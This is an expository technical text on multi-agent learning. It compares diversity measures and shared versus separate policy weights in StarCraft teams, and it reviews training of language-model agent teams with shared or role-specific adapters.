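Bettini and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance over the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence because the divergence grows without limit as policies become more certain. If two robots' average speeds stay at 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 18 when the spread is 0.1 and 1,800 when the spread is 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 0.6 in both cases. The role diversity scores of Hu and colleagues use Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a high score can partly reflect how certain the agents are.

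Bettini and colleagues also wanted the measure to fall when more agents behave alike. If a fourth robot copies the slower two at the first observation, the mean distance there drops from 0.4 to 0.3. A single specialist therefore has little effect on the score of a large team, which can be low even if the whole team depends on that specialist. If one agent differs from all the others by a distance d and the others behave identically, the SND of a team of n agents is 2d/n. With one permanent decoy, the SND would be a third of the decoy's distance from the others in a team of six Zealots, but only 7% of it in a team of 27 Marines.

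The score is always zero for a plain shared policy, because the same network gives the same output for the same observation. A hurt Marine that retreats and a healthy one that fires would therefore count as identical. Bettini and colleagues intend the measure for agents with separate policies. If a shared policy also receives an agent ID, the score is zero when the ID counts as part of the observation, but it can be positive when each agent keeps its own ID while receiving the same observation as the others.

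Hu and colleagues average each agent's action probabilities over a stretch of the battle. Their measure has the opposite strengths. It detects differences that come from observations, but it can miss differences between agents that take turns.

| Behaviour | Distance at the same observation | Distance between actions averaged over time |
|---|---|---|
| One network; the hurt Marine retreats and the healthy one fires | 0 | Above 0 |
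| Separate networks; one Marine fires on odd steps and the other on even steps | Above 0 | About 0 |
| Separate networks; one Zealot always lures and the others fight | Above 0 | Above 0 |

Specialisation also makes the measured distance between policies harder to interpret. Testing every possible observation is impossible, so Bettini and colleagues use observations collected while the team plays. If one Zealot always lures the enemy, many of these observations come from a situation its teammates never experience. The teammates' networks still produce outputs for those observations but were never trained on them, so some of the measured distance may not reflect how the team plays.

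### Programs that play StarCraft

It is hard to tell why a neural network chooses an action, but StarCraft policies no longer have to be neural networks. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the source code of SMAC to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-6 Astra. The agent wrote a program for each map, tested it in battles and revised it, without training a network for the task.

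Every unit runs its own copy of the program, which receives only that unit's observation, its previous action, a list of the actions it may take, and its number. The program is therefore a shared policy with an agent ID, and one can see exactly where it uses the ID.

The table gives the average win rates, in percent, of three separately written programs per map and of three QMIX teams trained for about two million steps. The last column describes the one program per map that Zhang and colleagues print in full.

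| Map | Allied team | Programs | QMIX | Main use of the ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 100.0 | 69.8 | A slight preference for moving north or south near enemies |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 99.3 | 0.0 | Direction of movement in the first two steps at most |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 Marines | 85.3 | 94.8 | Place in the opening formation and order of choosing targets |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 100.0 | 6.3 | Direction of search when no enemy is in sight |

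On the mixed map, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, a unit that has seen no enemy for eight steps searches in a direction set by its ID. Even-numbered units sweep east and odd-numbered units sweep west, so they cover more ground. The main combat rules do not use the ID. A Stalker retreats when an enemy Zealot comes too close, and for a few steps after each shot it starts retreating when the Zealot is farther away. Each allied Zealot ranks the enemy Stalkers it can see by distance, health and shield, and attacks the first on its list. In one recorded battle, all five Zealots attacked the same Stalker for ten steps and then switched to another together. They did not need separate roles or communication, because the same rule applied to similar views gave them the same target.

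The program for corridor uses no decoy. After the opening steps, all six Zealots follow the same rules. They move south until an enemy is next to them or the opening phase ends, and then attack enemies within reach, starting with the weakest. They may be forming something like the wall that Samvelyan and colleagues expected. Each of the three programs for this map won at least 98 of 100 battles, and on average they lost just over two of their six Zealots. A team can therefore win almost every battle on corridor without sending a Zealot away to die, although the Zealots' first steps differ, which may help them get into position.

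In the even simpler program for 3s_vs_5z, each Stalker shoots at the weakest enemy in range, retreats for several steps and shoots again. The program never uses the part of the observation that describes teammates, so the Stalkers cannot be reacting to each other. All three programs for the map won every test battle, about three quarters of them without losing a Stalker.

The ID could still matter there. When a Stalker chooses where to move, the program scores each direction mainly by how far it leads from the enemies. It then adds 0.03 for south if the Stalker is number 0 and for north if it is number 1 or 2. This decides only near-ties, but the program also adds 0.15 for repeating the previous move. A tie broken at the start of the battle could therefore send one Stalker south and two north for some time, spreading them out without any explicit rule for doing so.

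The ID plays the largest role on 8m_vs_9m. Each Marine uses its ID to take a place in a curved line during the first four steps, and later to help avoid wasted shots. It goes through the teammates it can see in ID order, works out which enemy each would shoot, and subtracts the expected damage from that enemy's health. When it reaches its own ID, it picks its target. If an enemy has a tenth of its health left and everyone is in range, the first two Marines fire at it and the third chooses another.

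This resembles an autoregressive policy, except that each Marine calculates its teammates' choices instead of observing them. It works only when the Marines see roughly the same things. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the sight radius from 9 to 5, the win rate of these programs fell from 85% to 4%. The win rate of the 3s_vs_5z programs, one of which ignores teammates, fell only to 93%. The shorter radius also hides enemies, so the loss of information about teammates may explain only part of the drop.

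Of the four printed programs, the one with the most elaborate division of labour is thus for the only map on which QMIX won more often. The division did not necessarily hurt the team, since eight Marines against nine may simply be harder to program for. Zhang and colleagues did not report any test with the ID rules removed, so we don't know how using the ID affects the number of battles the programs win. One could easily run such a test by deleting the 0.03 preference, or the opening moves on corridor, and replaying the same battles.

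### Testing whether a role matters

Watching a team or reading its program can show that a role exists, but testing whether the role helps the team win requires changing it. Guo and colleagues did something close to this when they moved trained teams to battles of a different size without further training. For teams with separate networks, they removed some Marines' networks in smaller battles and gave the added Marines in larger battles copies of randomly chosen networks. The table shows win rates in percent. Both HAPPO columns use the method that updates agents one at a time.

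| Battle | SHPPO | HAPPO, separate networks | HAPPO, one shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m (training) | 85.5 | 81.0 | 70.5 |
| 7m_vs_8m | 42.5 | 2.5 | 40.5 |
| 6m_vs_7m | 17.5 | 2.5 | 12.7 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 70.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 |

The team with separate networks did better than the shared network in the original battle, but it almost stopped winning when one of its eight members was removed. The difficulty of the new battle cannot explain this, since the shared network still won 40.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues suggest that each Marine's policy had become too closely fitted to the original team. The Marines may have relied on particular teammates to do particular jobs, in which case their roles mattered. But each network had also learned from only one Marine's position, and a new battle changes what every Marine sees. That narrow experience could make the networks fail even if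 the Marines had never divided any work.

A cleaner experiment would leave the battle unchanged and block only the decoy role. On the corridor map, one could override the first decoy's orders and keep it with the group. If the team then lost much more often, luring would be part of the reason it wins. If another Zealot ran off instead, the role would matter more than which agent fills it. If the team won just as often, luring would be a habit left over from training.

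One could test whether the role needs different weights by training a single network to copy the actions of the whole CDS team, once with an agent ID and once without. If the copy without an ID won as often as the original team, the Zealots' observations and memories would be enough to assign the roles. Individual weights might still have helped the team discover the tactic, since a network that can imitate a strategy may not find it by trial and error.

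## Teams of copies of one language model

Developers also build teams from copies of one language model. One copy may write a program while another writes tests for it. The copies start with the same weights, and developers can then train one shared set for the whole team or a separate set for each role.

A language model's policy maps a prompt (its observation) to text (its action). Researchers often leave the model unchanged and train an adapter, a much smaller set of weights added to it. As with smaller networks, agents can share all their weights, share them within groups or share none, and *UnityMAS-O* (2026) supports all three. Sharing saves more memory with models this large, and *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) defends it partly because five separate models would take five times the memory of one. Separate adapters need much less memory than separate models.

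### Role prompts as agent IDs

When agents share a model, a role prompt specifies which agent the model is acting for. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) used two prompts for a coding team, so the same weights can either write a Python program that solves a problem or write a test input with the expected output.

A network has to be trained to use a one-hot ID, but a role prompt can change a language model's behaviour at once, because it gives instructions in terms the model has already learned, such as "unit test". Without further training, two prompted copies of the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 solved 71% of path-planning problems, compared with 12% for one copy. The role prompts do not explain the whole gain, because one member of the team also wrote code for the system to run.

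*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that giving GPT-4o-mini agents professional titles brought no gain over prompting them without a role. Roles helped only when they came with a capability that constrained how the agent worked.

Agents with different role prompts usually have different jobs and read different inputs. They are more like a Marine and a Medivac than two Marines, which limits what we can learn from them about identical agents.

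### Copies that must choose differently

Untrained copies have the same difficulty as agents with a plain shared policy in the XOR game. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested copies that had to choose targets at the same time without exchanging messages. When they needed to choose different targets, no team completed an episode at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always gives its most probable answer. This is expected when the prompts are identical, but the teams also failed when the prompts named one copy Leader and the other Follower. The copies could have used these labels to choose different targets, but the model had no convention for doing so.

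Predicting the other copy's choice helped when the two copies needed to choose different targets, because even an imperfect prediction could lead them to do so. Prediction was not enough when both had to choose the same target.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model do well in games that reward matching actions and poorly in games that require different ones. Information that both players are the same model does not help them choose different actions, and can make them more likely to choose the same one.

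Random numbers can solve the problem if agents can communicate once before acting. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent broadcasts a string of random bits, and the order of the strings determines who does what. With ten bits each, two agents have a 1 in 1,024 chance of drawing the same string.

### Shared and role-specific weights

Zhao and colleagues trained some two-agent teams with shared weights and others with separate weights for each role. Their method samples four answers from an agent, makes the better ones more likely, and continues the conversation with the best. It compares only answers by the same agent at the same turn, because other answers respond to different prompts. The reward combines the team's result with how well the agent did its own part.

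The table shows accuracy in percent for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Task | Shared, 1.7 billion weights | Per role, 1.7 billion | Shared, 8 billion | Per role, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
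| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Separate weights helped most consistently with code, where writing programs and writing tests are distinct jobs. On OlympiadBench, the smaller model did better with shared weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent that writes code for a mathematics problem also has to reason, so it benefits from the other agent's training data. The larger model did not do better with shared weights. The AIME results are less informative because each year's exams have only 30 problems, so a gap of seven points is about two problems.

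When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two trained policies on path planning, accuracy fell from 96% to 6%, which shows that the weights had specialised. Yet one shared set of weights also reached 96%, so a single model with role prompts could learn both jobs.

Later studies mostly favour separate weights for distinct roles. In *Multi²* (2026), role-specific adapters beat a shared one on all five reported scores, by 6 to 25 points. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained one role to search for information and another to write the answer. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate adapters finished ahead. This fits the idea that sharing first spreads useful experience and later hinders specialisation.

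### Three workflows at three sizes

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made the broadest comparison. They trained three kinds of team:

- In Eval-Opt, a generator answers a problem and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism.
- In Voting, three voters answer independently and an aggregator produces the final answer from theirs.
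- In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

Zeng and colleagues trained each team on mathematics and on code, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. For each combination, they compared one adapter shared by the whole team with a separate adapter for each role, for a total of 36 training runs. All roles received the same reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, within the first 300 training steps.

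| Model size | Team | Mathematics, per role | Mathematics, shared | Code, per role | Code, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Eval-Opt | 39.5 | 29.5 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| 0.6 billion | Voting | 28.5 | 28.3 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.6 billion | Orch-Workers | 36.0 | 31.6 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| 1.7 billion | Eval-Opt | 57.6 | 50.5 | 22.7 | 16.2 |
| 1.7 billion | Voting | 50.9 | 46.5 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
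| 1.7 billion | Orch-Workers | 55.5 | 52.3 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 billion | Eval-Opt | 75.2 | 65.8 | 30.3 | 38.1 |
| 4 billion | Voting | 68.1 | 59.4 | 32.2 | 29.7 |
| 4 billion | Orch-Workers | 67.9 | 69.6 | 33.6 | 31.3 |

Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about two points as ties. By that standard, separate adapters did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons, and the shared adapter did better in one (Eval-Opt on code with the largest model). That exception is doubtful because the run with separate adapters ended early, and the two scored about the same at a similar stage of training. Each combination had only one run, so the smaller gaps could easily change if the runs were repeated.

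In both arrangements, the three voters share an adapter with each other, and so do the three workers. The table can therefore show the effect of giving different roles separate weights, but not whether identical voters would gain from different weights. The voters show no sign of dividing the work. On about 30% of mathematics problems, some voters were right and others wrong, which is close to the rate expected from independent attempts.

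Specialised training was often unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues trained one model alone on the same problems and placed it in every role. It did about as well as the trained Voting and Orch-Workers teams, or better. The largest model trained this way scored 76.1% on mathematics in the Orch-Workers team, above both trained versions of that team. Only Eval-Opt with separate adapters beat this baseline, on mathematics at all three model sizes and on code at the two smaller ones.

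The Eval-Opt agents learned to divide the work, but much of the benefit came from getting around a limit on answer length. On mathematics, the generator learned to finish its first answer mainly when that answer was likely to be right. The evaluator sent unfinished answers back, and the generator completed many of them on the next attempt. With the largest model, accuracy rose from 40% on the first attempt to 75% at the end, but a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer did as well as the trained evaluator. A model trained alone also reached 76.3% when Zeng and colleagues let it write an answer three times as long.

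### How short answers dominate a shared update

Shared adapters usually learned more slowly, and Zeng and colleagues measured each role's gradient to find out why. In the Voting team with 1.7 billion weights, the aggregator's answers on mathematics averaged 163 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the voters' answers averaged 2,241. Training averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so each aggregator token counts almost 14 times as much as a voter token.

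The table shows the gradient size of the role that decides the outcome, as a share of the sum of all the roles' gradient sizes. The ranges cover several points in training.

| Team with a shared adapter | Deciding role | Share if every answer contributed equally | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 0.6 billion, mathematics | Aggregator | 25% | 54–78% |
| Voting, 1.7 billion, mathematics | Aggregator | 25% | 76–90% |
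| Voting, 4 billion, mathematics | Aggregator | 25% | 91–96% |
| Eval-Opt, 1.7 billion, mathematics | Evaluator | 50% | 79–95% |
| Orch-Workers, 4 billion, mathematics | Synthesizer | 20% | 30–76% |
| Voting, 1.7 billion, code | Aggregator | 25% | 15–33% |
| Eval-Opt, 0.6 billion, code | Evaluator | 50% | 52–62% |

The imbalance mostly disappears on code, where the roles' answers are closer in length.

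The aggregator's updates seem to dilute the voters' updates rather than oppose them, as they would in gradient conflict. If the aggregator's and voters' gradients are orthogonal and make up 90.3% and 9.7% of the summed size, the voters' part of the combined update is 0.097² / (0.903² + 0.097²), or about 1.1%. The lowest value Zeng and colleagues measured for the 1.7-billion-weight Voting team was 0.9%. At the top of the range, the same calculation gives 8.7%, and they measured 8.5%. Strongly opposed gradients would have given negative values. Loussouarn and colleagues found similar dilution among the phases of a single agent's task.

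To test the explanation, Zeng and colleagues gave longer answers more weight in this team's training. The shared adapter then reached 90% of the gain used for comparison at step 136 instead of step 281. This was almost as fast as separate adapters, and its best accuracy was close to theirs.

### Accuracy that falls after its peak

Teams with separate adapters had a different problem. On mathematics, the Voting and Orch-Workers teams that used the two larger models got worse after peaking. The Voting team with the 1.7-billion-weight model fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300, when the team with a shared adapter scored 46.5%. Whether separate or shared adapters look better therefore depends on when training stops.

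The voters' answers filled three batches, so their adapter received three updates in each training step while the aggregator's received one. During training, the voters' word choices became more random and more of their answers hit the length limit. Zeng and colleagues also trained one model alone with three updates per step, and it declined too, so teamwork was not the cause. The shared adapter also declined once longer answers counted for more.

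Merging the three updates into one solved the problem for at least 500 steps. Accuracy reached 60.9%, ten points above the original peak, though after more than twice as many steps. The gap between separate and shared adapters in this team had been only 4.4 points. The number of updates mattered more than whether the agents shared weights, as the learning rate did in the StarCraft-like SMAX battles. Zeng and colleagues note that the released code for *Dr. MAS* (2026), another method for training such teams, already gives every model the same number of updates.

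### Why separate weights do better here than in StarCraft

On most StarCraft maps, a shared policy with an agent ID beat separate policies, while in language-model teams separate weights usually do better. One likely reason is that splitting the data between agents does less harm to a language-model adapter, because it starts from a model that can already write programs and solve equations. The roles in language-model teams also differ more, since a generator and an evaluator need different skills, whereas Marines share most of theirs. No experiment has separated these two explanations.

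Shared rewards cause a similar problem in language-model teams and in StarCraft. They reinforce a voter's wrong answer whenever the rest of the team succeeds, just as a StarCraft unit earns points for its teammates' kills. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded each voter for its own answer instead of the team's, the peak rose from 50.9% to 56.0%.

### Copies with the same job

Separate weights can make copies differ even without role prompts. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven otherwise identical agents each had their own adapter. Random differences in the adapters' starting weights determined which role each agent drifted towards, just as noise separates the two policies in XOR.

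*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether copies benefit from learning from different data. Three copies, called generators, first answer a problem. Three more, called critics, read a summary of the other answers and write new ones. A majority vote then picks the final answer, which the method uses in place of the true answer for training. Each generator trains on its own answers that match the vote. Each critic trains on its own successful revisions, including some that corrected a wrong first answer.

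At first, the generators differ only because the model chooses words at random. Each then learns from its own answers, so their weights diverge. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 competition mathematics problems after one round of training, with standard errors of about two percentage points.

| Base model | Debate without training | One trained model for all copies | Separately trained generators, no critics | Separately trained generators and critics |
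|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral | 18.2 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |

The full method did best with every base model, but separately trained generators without critics did no better than one trained model used for all copies. The gain may therefore come mainly from training critics for a different job. However, removing the critics also removes a chance to correct mistakes, which could explain some of the difference. The test without critics is the closest of these experiments to a team of identical Marines, and it showed no benefit from separate weights alone.

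Differences between copies may matter more when training continues. Over five rounds, the full method raised Phi-3's accuracy from 58.8% to 66.0%. A single trained model stopped improving after the first round, and its answers became more alike. Making that model's word choices more random did not raise its performance to that of the full method.

Subramaniam and colleagues also tried agent IDs with Llama-3, starting each prompt with a label such as GEN1 or CRIT1 and a short description of the job. This team scored 50.8%, about the same as ordinary debate and well below the full method's 57.4%. The paper does not make clear whether the model with IDs was trained. If it was not, the result is a poor test of IDs, because an untrained model has no more reason to treat GEN1 and GEN2 differently than it had to send a Leader and a Follower to different targets.
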